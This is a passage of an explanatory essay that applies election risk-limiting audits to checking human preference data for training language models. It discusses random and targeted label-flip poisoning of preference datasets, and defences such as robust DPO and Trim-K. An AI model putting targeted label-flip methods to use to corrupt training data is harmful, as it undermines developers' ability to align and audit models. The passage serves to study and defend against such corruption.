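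The statistician Philip Stark's SHANGRLA framework ("sets of half-average nulls generate risk-limiting audits") gives every assertion the same form. A rule assigns each ballot a nonnegative number, and the assertion is that the average over all ballots exceeds ½. For "Alice got more votes than Bob", a vote for Alice counts as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and anything else as ½, so the average exceeds ½ exactly when Alice is ahead. Auditors test each assertion by trying to reject its opposite, that the average is ½ or less.

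Auditors can test all the assertions with one sample. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections*, a 2021 paper on party-list elections, sets out the procedure. The auditors draw ballots, apply every rule to each one, and accept an assertion once the evidence for it is strong enough. They confirm the result when they have accepted every assertion. Testing several assertions doesn't raise the risk of confirming a wrong winner, because if the winner is wrong, at least one assertion is false, and the auditors would have to accept it to confirm the result.

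Many voting rules fit this form. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024) notes that any linear combination of tallies, in which each kind of ballot adds a fixed number of points, can become a SHANGRLA assertion. The Borda count already adds up points this way. For IRV, someone first has to find a set of assertions sufficient to confirm the winner. Blom, Stuckey and Teague's RAIRE algorithm finds them by searching backwards through the possible elimination orders, much as the margin calculation does.

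The 86-ballot election from the margin calculation shows how much this can save. W won, and 18 elimination orders would have elected someone else. Four assertions rule out all 18:

- W has more first choices (40) than there are ballots ranking X above W (26).
- W has more first choices (40) than there are ballots ranking Z above W (5).
- X has more first choices (21) than Z (5).
- With only W, X and Y left, X has more votes (26) than Y (20).

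By the first two assertions, W always outlasts X and Z, so neither can win. Y could win only in a final against W, after X and Z had gone out. If X had gone out first, X would have had no more votes than Z, which contradicts the third assertion. If Z had gone out first and X next, X would have had no more votes than Y, which contradicts the fourth.

To test the fourth assertion, the auditors give a ballot 1 if it ranks X highest among W, X and Y, 0 if it ranks Y highest, and ½ if it ranks W highest. The average is 46/86, or about 0.535. X leads Y by six votes, the smallest lead in the set. Three changed ballots would erase it, which is the same number as the election's true margin.

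RAIRE uses the electronic records to choose assertions that should take few paper ballots to test. Observers don't have to trust RAIRE or the records, because they can check that the assertions rule out every other winner. If errors in the records led RAIRE to choose a false assertion, the sample of paper ballots will probably fail to confirm it.

San Francisco tried the method on its 2019 race for district attorney. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *You can do RLAs for IRV*, report that a sample of 200 ballots reduced the measured risk to 0.003, below the limit of 0.05. Three pairs of people entered the votes in under an hour, excluding the time spent fetching the ballots. This trial could not confirm the election result because it covered only the postal ballots. Suzy Loftus won among those, but Chesa Boudin won the election.

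*Celebrating the Country's First RCV Risk-Limiting Audit with Stephanie Gnoza* (Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center, 2024) describes the audit of Boulder's 2023 mayoral election as the first real ranked-choice risk-limiting audit in the country. Aaron Brockett had won the final round by 16,823 votes to 15,592. The county checked 232 ballot cards at a 3% risk limit and found no discrepancies. Colorado's state audit software couldn't handle ranked contests at the time, so the county used its own open-source tool. The state software was first tested on a ranked contest in November 2025, in a pilot audit of the Fort Collins mayoral race (City of Fort Collins, *Election Code Committee Meeting*, 2026). The official audit that year still targeted state and county contests.

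RAIRE needs electronic vote records, which most Australian lower-house elections lack because officials count the ballots by hand. Ek, Stark and colleagues designed AWAIRE for those cases. It starts from every elimination order that would produce a different winner. Each order implies several conditions (for example, that Z has fewer votes than X in the first round), so refuting any one of them rules out that order. AWAIRE keeps a running score of the evidence against each condition and, as the sample grows, gives more weight to the conditions with the most evidence against them. The weights used for a ballot depend only on earlier ballots, so the auditors can't pick their bets after seeing the outcome, and the gambler's bound still applies.

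The first implementation of adaptive audits for instant-runoff (IRV) elections tracked every elimination order separately, which limited it to six candidates. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that starts with the last round, examines earlier rounds only where necessary, and can handle elections with 55 candidates.

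### Oakland: sound ballots, wrong winner

In November 2022, three candidates ran for a seat on the school board in Oakland, California, and Nick Resnick was wrongly certified the winner. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, calls this the first documented case in the United States of a processing error producing the wrong winner in a ranked-choice election. The scanners had read the ballots, but one setting in the counting software was wrong.

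Some voters had left their first choice blank or written in someone who wasn't an official candidate. Under Oakland's rules, such a ballot moves straight to the voter's next choice. According to the Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally*, the software instead suspended 235 of these ballots during the first round. Without them, Mike Hutchinson came last and was eliminated. Had the software included them, the first-round totals would have been 10,015 for Resnick, 8,227 for Hutchinson and 8,190 for Pecolia Manigo. Manigo would have been eliminated instead, and most of her transferred ballots would have gone to Hutchinson, who would have beaten Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165.

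The county had released the electronic record of every ballot, and researchers at FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting, used it to recount the votes. A post on Election Law Blog says the registrar confirmed the mistake less than a week after the researchers reported it. The county announced the mistake on 28 December. Resnick resigned, and a judge allowed Hutchinson to take the seat in March 2023.

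Comparing the paper ballots with the electronic records alone would have missed this error, since the records were right. In the San Francisco pilot, separate software counted the records before anyone drew a ballot and compared the winner with the reported one. The same step would have exposed the Oakland error, provided that the second program didn't share the wrong setting.

Confirming Hutchinson's win from the paper ballots would have taken much more work. Hutchinson led Manigo by 37 votes in the corrected first round, so 19 misread ballots could have reversed that lead. At a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit would have needed to check roughly 3,900 of the 26,432 ballots, even if every one of them matched.

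### An audit for the three-answer example

The following constructed design applies these methods to the hundred labellers and their answers A, B and C. Under the Borda count, B has 128 points, A has 107 and C has 65. The developer says that human preference data supports B. An auditor can test a different part of this claim with each of three checks: rerunning the computation, comparing the records with what labellers chose, and putting the sampled comparisons to new people.

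An auditor can check the computation without sampling by taking the stored comparisons as given and fitting the scores again, preferably with independently written software, to see whether B still comes first. The nearest equivalent of the Oakland error would be a majority-vote step left on by mistake. A would then win even though every label was sound, and rerunning the developer's own script would give A again. To recognise the error, the auditor needs a written statement of the rule the developer meant to use.

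Checking the records requires a separate trace of each original choice. The auditor draws comparisons at random and checks whether the training file agrees with that trace. B leads A by 21 points over 300 comparisons, so at least 3.5% of the records must be wrong if B didn't really win. In a large dataset with the same proportions, 85 matching records in a row confirm that B beats A at a 5% risk limit. The same 85 are more than enough to confirm B's much larger lead over C.

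It is worth trying this check on files with known faults:

- Suppose a script had reversed 11 in every 300 comparisons and so put B ahead wrongly. The chance that all 85 sampled records match is about 4%, just inside the limit.
- Suppose a script had swapped every comparison between B and C, which puts C first. A third of the records are now wrong, and ten draws have a 98% chance of hitting at least one.
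- Suppose 1% of the records are wrong and B really did win. The auditor still has a 57% chance of finding a mismatch among the first 85, and would usually need a larger sample.
- Suppose a filter had deleted 22 of B's wins, which puts A first. Every record left in the file is genuine, so a sample drawn from the file finds nothing wrong.

The last case is why election officials keep a list of all ballot cards separate from the electronic records. Boulder's list and its record file each had 119,772 entries. A preference audit would likewise have to sample from a list of everything labellers submitted, not from the file the developer trained on.

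Asking new people tests whether a wider population would also put B ahead of A. The unit can be a person who ranks all three answers. Each person's ranking gives B between two points more than A and two points fewer. Adding two to that difference and dividing by four turns it into a number from 0 to 1:

| Ranking, best to worst | B's points minus A's | Number for the audit | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
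| A, B, C | −1 | 0.25 | 37% |
| A, C, B | −2 | 0 | 15% |
| B, A, C | +1 | 0.75 | 3% |
| B, C, A | +2 | 1 | 40% |
| C, B, A | +1 | 0.75 | 5% |

The average is 0.5525, and the claim that B's Borda total exceeds A's has become the claim that this average is above ½.

Ek, Stark and colleagues test such averages with a formula called ALPHA. For a very large population, it multiplies a running product by 1 + 4(η − ½)(x − ½) for each person, where x is the person's number and η is the auditor's guess at the average. With η set to 0.5525, a person who ranks B, C, A multiplies the product by 1.105, and one who ranks A, C, B multiplies it by 0.895. The logarithm of the product grows by about 0.0074 per person on average and has to reach ln 20, or about 3, so the audit takes about 400 people on average. Setting η to 0.58, the best fixed value for these proportions, reduces this to about 350. The claim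 that B beats C has an average of 0.6575, and checking it takes only about 35 people, who can be the first 35 of the same sample.

The auditor could also ask each new person about a single pair. Checking that B wins more comparisons than A would then be like auditing a contest in which B has 128 votes, A has 107 and 65 go to neither. The BRAVO formula estimates that this would take about 970 answers.

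| Check | What the auditor samples | Number needed at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the computation | Nothing; it uses the whole file | – |
| Records against original choices | Single comparisons | 85, if all match |
| Records against original choices | Labellers' complete rankings | 56, if all match |
| New people | Single comparisons | About 970 on average |
| New people | Complete rankings | About 400 on average |

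The auditor has to count a new person's answer as a new vote, as in a polling audit. The auditor can't save effort by treating it as the paper ballot and counting a discrepancy whenever it differs from the stored label, because two people can disagree without either record being wrong. With these hundred labellers, a new person drawn from the same population would disagree with the stored label about 44% of the time, even if the file were perfect.

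New answers also contain mistakes, and people don't always give the same answer twice. If one new answer in ten were reversed at random, the lead would shrink by a fifth and the average sample would grow from 970 to about 1,470. The result also depends on who gives the new answers. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-admissions chatbot example, new labellers from the same well-off majority would confirm that the chatbot should say less about grants for poorer students.

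None of these checks tests the choice of voting rule. Under IRV, A beats B by 52 to 48 in the same population. Confirming A as the IRV winner would take a sample of about 3,800 complete rankings on average, and the same sample would almost certainly confirm B as the Borda winner.

### Where preference data has no equivalent

An election audit needs something to compare the computer's records with. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) requires an indelible record that the voter could verify and that officials can sample and count independently. Ek, Blom and colleagues add that the collection of these records must be demonstrably complete, because otherwise no procedure can guarantee any chance of catching a wrong outcome. A labeller's click usually has no separate record of this kind. If the interface mixes up the two answers before it saves the choice, every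 later copy of the record will contain the same mistake.

Developers could create a substitute when they collect the data. The interface could show labellers the stored choice, with the text of the preferred answer, and ask them to confirm it. Someone outside the company could keep a copy that nobody can alter. A substitute would be much harder to create afterwards, because asking the original labellers again would mix recording errors with changes of mind.

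A practical reward model also doesn't simply add up points, as the Borda count does, so no fixed set of numbers, one per comparison, has an average that exceeds ½ exactly when the fitted model prefers B. Uneven sampling of pairs causes the same problem even for an unconstrained model.

Election researchers face a milder form of this problem with the single transferable vote, where a ballot's value changes as candidates win seats. In *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025) find that the chance of constructing a full audit drops substantially as the number of seats rises, though they can often still verify most of the winners. An auditor of a reward model might similarly confirm some simple claims about the comparisons without being able to show that those claims imply the fitted ranking.

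Rivest and Shen proposed the Bayesian audit in 2012. As Blom, Stuckey and Teague describe it, the auditor uses the sampled ballots to simulate many plausible versions of the whole election, counts each one, and checks how often the reported winner loses. The method needs no assertions and works for any rule that a computer can run, including a reward model. But the auditor would have to fit the reward model again for each simulated election. The result also depends on the auditor's starting assumptions, so it doesn't carry the same guarantee as a risk limit.

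An auditor can always measure the rate of recording errors, however the records are used afterwards. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) defines the noise level of an election as the share of ballots whose paper and electronic versions differ, and the same definition works for preference comparisons. If 149 randomly drawn records all match the original choices, the auditor can rule out an error rate of 2% or more at the 5% level. To conclude that the remaining errors couldn't have changed the result, the auditor would still need proof that the fit can withstand that many errors.

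A reward model ranks answers to every prompt, so an audit would also have to confirm many separate results. If a thousand prompts each had proportions like those in the example, confirming all thousand rankings would take 85,000 record checks. Most datasets also don't have large tallies for each prompt. Xiao and colleagues note that usually only one labeller judges each pair, which leaves nothing to sample. An audit of such data could confirm its error rate, or a claim that pools many prompts, such as that longer answers win more often than shorter ones.

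Finally, the guarantee in an election audit comes from the full count at the end. Colorado law, in FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*, defines an incorrect outcome as one that differs from what a full recount would give. Even in elections, though, the result of a full count can depend on the rules for interpreting ballots. McCune describes a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, that ended in a tie at 8,529 votes each. Roberto Rodriguez won after a hand recount. If Portland had used Minneapolis's rules for ballots with skipped or double-marked rankings, the software would have put Brandon Mazer ahead by 8,552 to 8,539. Portland had its own rules, which the recount had to follow.

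For preference data, a full recount could mean restoring every original click, asking the same labellers again, or asking a whole new population, and these could produce different winners. Only the original clicks are a fixed set that an auditor could finish counting. If the wider population were evenly split between A and B, an audit based on new people's answers would have at most a 5% chance of confirming B, and would otherwise continue until the budget ran out. The developer would have to decide beforehand when to stop, and whether to release the model if the audit had not confirmed anything by then.

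## The view that labels are noisy measurements whose errors largely cancel

In the example of A, B and C, 11 wrong labels out of 300 can change the winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the share of flipped labels in most real preference data at 5% to 20%, which would mean 15 to 60 wrong labels in the example. If we judged results by their margins, hardly any this close would count as safe.

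Many machine-learning researchers would say that a worst-case margin is too pessimistic a standard. In their view, labellers perceive a common quality in answers, and each comparison is an imperfect measurement of it. Independent errors push in both directions and largely cancel. A tired labeller, for example, makes mistakes without regard to which side benefits. These researchers would therefore use statistical tools, namely a model of the noise, a confidence interval, and a training loss that allows for errors (a robust loss).

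Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, make a related complaint about worst-case training methods. Because these methods guard against every possible change in the data, they also guard against prompts and answers that rarely occur, which can slow learning from more common ones.

### Sixty random flips and eleven chosen ones

The simplest noise model has one number, the flip rate ε. Each recorded comparison has the same chance ε of being the reverse of the true one, independently of all the others. If a share p of comparisons truly favours one answer, the recorded share is on average

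p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flips therefore shrink every majority by the factor 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below one half, they don't reverse it on average.

Suppose the 300 comparisons in the example are all correct, and a careless process has a 20% chance of flipping each one, so that it flips about 60 in all. B starts 21 Borda points ahead of A.

- *The average lead.* The lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε = 0.6, to 12.6 points.
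- *The spread.* A flip in one of the 100 comparisons between A and B moves the lead by 2 points, and a flip in one of the 200 comparisons with C moves it by 1. The variance is 100 × 4 × 0.16 + 200 × 1 × 0.16 = 96, so the standard deviation is about 9.8 points.
- *The chance of a reversal.* A finishes ahead if the lead falls to −1 or below. With the usual half-point correction, that is 13.1 points below the average, or 1.34 standard deviations. The normal approximation gives a chance of about 9%.

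Flipping any eleven of B's 48 wins over A puts A ahead. Flipping eleven labels at random would do so less than once in a billion tries, because all eleven would have to be among those 48.

| Flip rate | Average number of flips in 300 | B's average lead | Chance that A finishes ahead | Same chance with 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 18.9 | 0.01% | negligible |
| 10% | 30 | 16.8 | 0.9% | negligible |
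| 20% | 60 | 12.6 | 9% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 90 | 8.4 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 120 | 4.2 | 35% | 13% |

The last column is the best argument for the noise view. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, randomly flipping labels at a rate of 20% almost never changes the winner. Someone choosing which labels to flip would need 106 flips instead of 11 to change the winner, but that is still only 3.5% of the file.

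A developer sees only the recorded labels and must estimate the true lead from them. If 20% of the labels were randomly flipped, a recorded lead of 21 gives a best estimate of 21/0.6 = 35 points for the true lead, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 67. This interval accounts for the random flips but not for chance in which people did the labelling. Zero lies just outside it, so on this view the data narrowly supports B.

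### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this noise model into the loss that DPO minimises. For one comparison, let ℓ be the loss with the true label and ℓ′ the loss with the label reversed. The developer can compute both numbers but doesn't know which is which. So take a weighted sum, with weight a on the loss for the label as recorded and weight b on the loss for its reverse. Averaged over the chance of a flip, this sum is

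(1 − ε)(aℓ + bℓ′) + ε(aℓ′ + bℓ) = [(1 − ε)a + εb]ℓ + [εa + (1 − ε)b]ℓ′

For the average to equal the clean loss ℓ, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss as recorded − ε × loss reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, the method multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 4/3 and subtracts 1/3 of the loss on the reversed label, to compensate for the flipped labels it can't identify.

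In the ideal case where the fit amounts to a Borda count, robust DPO's correction turns B's lead of 21 into 35, the same estimate as before. It multiplies every other lead by the same factor, so it can never change the order of the answers, even if random flips have put the wrong one first. It does correct the size of the score gaps, which affects how far training moves the policy.

It also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a flip rate of ε increases the policy's error bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The clearest version of the result covers log-linear policies, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and requires a starting model whose answers vary enough in those features.

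To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the ground truth, and the researchers flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 training comparisons at random. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO scored 0.88 and robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO, an earlier remedy that adds some of the loss for the reversed label where robust DPO subtracts it, scored 0.83. The conditions suited the correction, since the flips were independent and had a single rate. The researchers had also kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

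### Methods without a single flip rate

Real labellers probably don't err equally often on every pair. Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst case within a limited range. It starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first answer, and allows the true share p to be anywhere that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

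where ρ sets the width of the range. Training then uses whichever end of the range makes the current model's loss larger. With ρ = 0.03, A's share against B could be anything from 43% to 61% instead of the recorded 52%, so a model that strongly favours either answer incurs a penalty. B's 80% against C could only range from 73% to 87%. In effect, the method penalises confidence most where labellers are nearly evenly split.

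But each pair usually has only one label, so q is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. To differ from DPO, the method needs repeated labels, scores from an AI judge, or artificially softened labels.

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, using plain DPO and the more cautious DPO-PRO. They counted how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred one. Without added noise, the best DPO-PRO setting won 32.6% of the time and plain DPO 29.8%. At a flip rate of 30%, DPO-PRO won 27.8% and plain DPO 28.2%. At 60%, DPO-PRO won 24.1% and plain DPO 21.8%, but most labels are reversed at that rate, so a cautious method may do better simply because it learns less from them.

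Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the method takes the chance of seeing that label to be

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, ½ means the label carries no information, and 0 means the method treats the label as reversed. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, lowers the weights of labels that the fit strongly contradicts, and then alternates between updating the policy and the weights. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

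Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with added random flips. The table gives each method's win rate, as judged by a reward model, against DPO trained without those flips, so 50% means the two are equally good.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
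| Robust DPO, given the true rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weighting | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Random errors did not cancel by themselves here, since plain DPO performed worse with every increase in the flip rate. Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even when it had the true flip rate. The two methods at the bottom, which adjust each comparison separately, did not get worse.

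It is less clear why these methods work. Reliability weighting flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the sound ones. PLC-DPO, a rival method from 2026, performed equally well even though it targeted flipped pairs no better than chance, with 20% of its correction falling on them at a flip rate of 20%. Both methods also beat plain DPO even when no flips were added. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training less aggressively on surprising labels, whether or not they are wrong.

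### How many flips it takes to halve the reward signal

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) directly measured the effect of random label errors on reward models. Wu took 160,800 training comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on each version and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

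The measure of signal was the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the test pairs. In Wu's fitted curves, this gap halves at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, changed far less. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

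The noise model explains most of this difference. Take a pair that 80% of labellers would decide the same way. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces that share to 68%. The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, almost by half, but the same answer stays ahead. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it hardly registers the change. (In an ideal fit with unlimited data, a flip rate of 25% would be enough to halve any gap. Gemma's figure is higher than that, and Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption.)

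A smaller gap need not do harm. The ideal policy depends on the tilt strength multiplied by the score, so if every gap halved, a developer could double the tilt strength and get the same model. Wu's results suggest that the gaps did not shrink evenly. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped, so length accounted for more of the remaining gaps as the signal about quality weakened.

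Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual rankings change. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. Still, a developer who checks only accuracy could fail to notice that one label in ten is wrong.

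Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. Picking with the clean model improved the answers by 0.335 points, while picking with the model with 50% swaps brought no improvement. Yet every corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. To notice the failure, a developer would need an outside standard, such as freshly checked labels or a model trained on data known to be clean. Wu found that statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they need a clean reference or several extra training runs.

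### Errors that are correlated or chosen

This argument depends on errors being independent of one another and of which answer benefits, and many sources of error are not. Suppose that A is the longest of the three answers and C the shortest, and that in one judgement out of five a hurried labeller simply picks the longer answer. This changes only about 23 of the 300 labels, because the longer answer would often have won anyway. A then leads by 126 to 122 on average, and finishes ahead about two-thirds of the time, compared with 9% for 60 random flips. With 3,000 comparisons, A finishes ahead 94% of the time. Collecting more data makes a shared habit more likely to decide the result, even though it makes random errors harmless.

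Software can cause the same trouble. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data months after its release.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu swapped the 30% of training pairs with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Swapping a random 30% changed the ranking of 20% of the test pairs, and swapping the clearest 30% changed 23%.

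The usual reply is that a better noise model can deal with these problems, but the developer has to suspect the cause of the errors first. A developer who suspects that labellers favour long answers can estimate how the flip rate depends on length and correct for it. When Luo and colleagues simulated label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, their method reduced the average error in the direction of the fitted preferences only from 0.59 to 0.57 radians. A fit with all labels corrected had an error of 0.15 radians.

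Reliability weighting can also count honest disagreement as error. If a minority of labellers wants something different, as the students who need grants do in the college-admissions example, their labels will conflict with the fitted model, as mistaken labels do.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) address deliberate labelling errors in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Instead of using a noise model, they assume only that at most K labels are wrong. In a log-linear policy, flipping a comparison's label changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount, whose size depends on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can calculate this size, called the impact score, without knowing whether the label is right. The Trim-K method deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight.

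Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest impact scores, and δ the next highest score. At every point in training, the average push on the policy's parameters under Trim-K then differs from the push that the full, clean data would give by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term is the bias from deleting sound comparisons, and the second is the effect of any flips among those that remain. Under further assumptions, this bound also limits how far the final policy can drift. It does not guarantee that any particular answer stays ranked first.

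Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, using a linear scorer on top of a fixed text-embedding model. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, by highest impact score, and by a targeted search for flips that would push training in the opposite direction. The table gives the KL divergence between the clean policy and the resulting one, so lower is better.

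| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with an extra pull to the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it did almost four times as badly as no correction. Its formula enlarges any lead in the labels. If eleven targeted flips give A a false lead of one point, a correction for 20% random noise increases that lead to 1.7 points.

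Trim-K did best against flips that the attacker chose with the same score that Trim-K uses for deletion. Against the targeted flips, it did worse than plain DPO unless the researchers added a pull towards the starting model, and that pull provided most of the protection.

The developer must also choose K without knowing the number of flips. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method throws away good data. In a test with 20% targeted flips, Yang and colleagues picked the K that kept the policy closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. In 21 of 36 cases, that K was below the true number of flips.

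Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, had earlier tried to remove the corruption instead of limiting its effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a table of the log-odds for every pair of answers has a regular structure, so a few altered entries stand out. Their algorithm separates these entries from the rest, and they prove that it recovers an approximately correct ranking. The proof requires many repeated comparisons of each pair, and it allows fewer than one corrupted entry per answer for every 1,024 answers in the table, so it allows none in a smaller table. The algorithm did recover the ranking of 15 answers after the researchers corrupted about 10% of the entries, but they altered those entries at random.

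Defenders of the noise view can fairly say that such attacks may be rare and that defences have drawbacks. Yang and colleagues call their 30% attack a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. In a smaller experiment on the same Reddit data, targeted flips of 5% moved plain DPO 0.015 away from the clean policy. Trim-K with the extra pull ended up 0.030 away, so the defence did more harm than the attack.

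Better statistics cannot fully make up for having only one label per comparison. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even the best possible test of that label, given the true scores, errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true score gap. For a pair that splits 52–48, like A and B, the error rate is 48%, hardly better than guessing. Flips are therefore hardest to find in close contests, which a few flips can decide.

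An auditor who can check stored labels against the original choices doesn't face that limit. The sample that gives the error rate also shows whether the errors cluster on one labeller, one pair or the longer answers. If they do, the factor 1 − 2ε no longer describes them. But the auditor can't detect a labeller whose original choice was dishonest.

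## The view that labellers and collectors have interests, so incentives matter more than margins

A labeller who cares how the model behaves may misreport on purpose, but statistical corrections treat wrong labels as accidents. A margin calculated from deliberately distorted labels is of limited use. On this view, the developer should first find rules for collecting and combining labels that give nobody a reason to distort them, and then worry about close results.

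Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting.

### Twenty-two labellers with a motive

In the example of A, B and C, B wins with 128 Borda points to A's 107 and C's 65. The 37 labellers who rank A, B, C would rather have A, but they already chose A over B and can do nothing more on that pair. However, the fit amounts to a Borda count, so B also gains points from its wins over C. Each of the 37 who falsely reports C over B takes one point from B. Twenty-one false reports bring B level with A, and a twenty-second puts A first by 107 to 106.

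The margin is only 11 comparisons, but that count requires reversing B's wins over A. Those wins come from the 48 labellers who prefer B to A, and they would be acting against their own interests by reversing them. The labellers who want A can close the gap by only one point each, instead of two. The difference is larger when counted in people. Six labellers could put A first by changing their whole rankings if anyone would take part, but it would take 22 if only people who gain from the change did.

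The lies would be hard to spot because the 22 labellers' comparisons contain no cycles and fit the ranking A, C, B, which 15 other labellers sincerely hold.

Lying is also risky. Suppose all 37 report C over B, and the three labellers who rank B, A, C respond by reporting C over A. C then wins with 105 points to A's 104 and B's 91, although only five labellers like C best.

Rules can rank in the opposite order when judged by incentives instead of margins. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, A wins by a margin of only 3 comparisons. Yet no group of labellers could gain by lying, because A is the favourite of 52 labellers and so beats both rivals whatever the other 48 report. In this example, the rule with the smaller margin is safer against self-interested labellers, though more vulnerable to a faulty script.

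Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule involves no chance and at least three options can win, then either the rule always picks the favourite of one fixed voter, or in some situations someone can gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't establish how common those situations are, or how many people would have to lie together. For a particular set of labels, a margin restricted to people with a motive to misreport measures the second quantity.

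### What strategyproof training costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer would have to give up to make honest answers the best strategy for labellers. In their model, each of k labellers values an answer by a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between people. A labeller can answer the comparisons as if they had other weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average benefit to the labellers.

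They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are open to manipulation. One of their examples has two labellers and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. One answer has half a unit of each feature, and the other has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labellers report honestly, the balanced answer wins, with a total benefit of 1 compared with ¾. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced answer's apparent total falls to ½ and the detailed answer wins, which raises the first labeller's benefit from ½ to ¾. In the worst case, a single liar can reduce the average benefit almost to zero by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

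Requiring strategyproofness can itself greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for any strategyproof method with k labellers, there are cases where it achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With a hundred labellers, that is about one hundredth.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each voter becomes a labeller who gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite option, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must follow one fixed labeller or never choose among more than two options. Both can go badly wrong:

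- Suppose the method follows one labeller, whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. It picks an option that benefits one person when another would have benefited nearly all k.
- Suppose the method only ever chooses between two fixed options. If everyone wants something else, almost nobody benefits.

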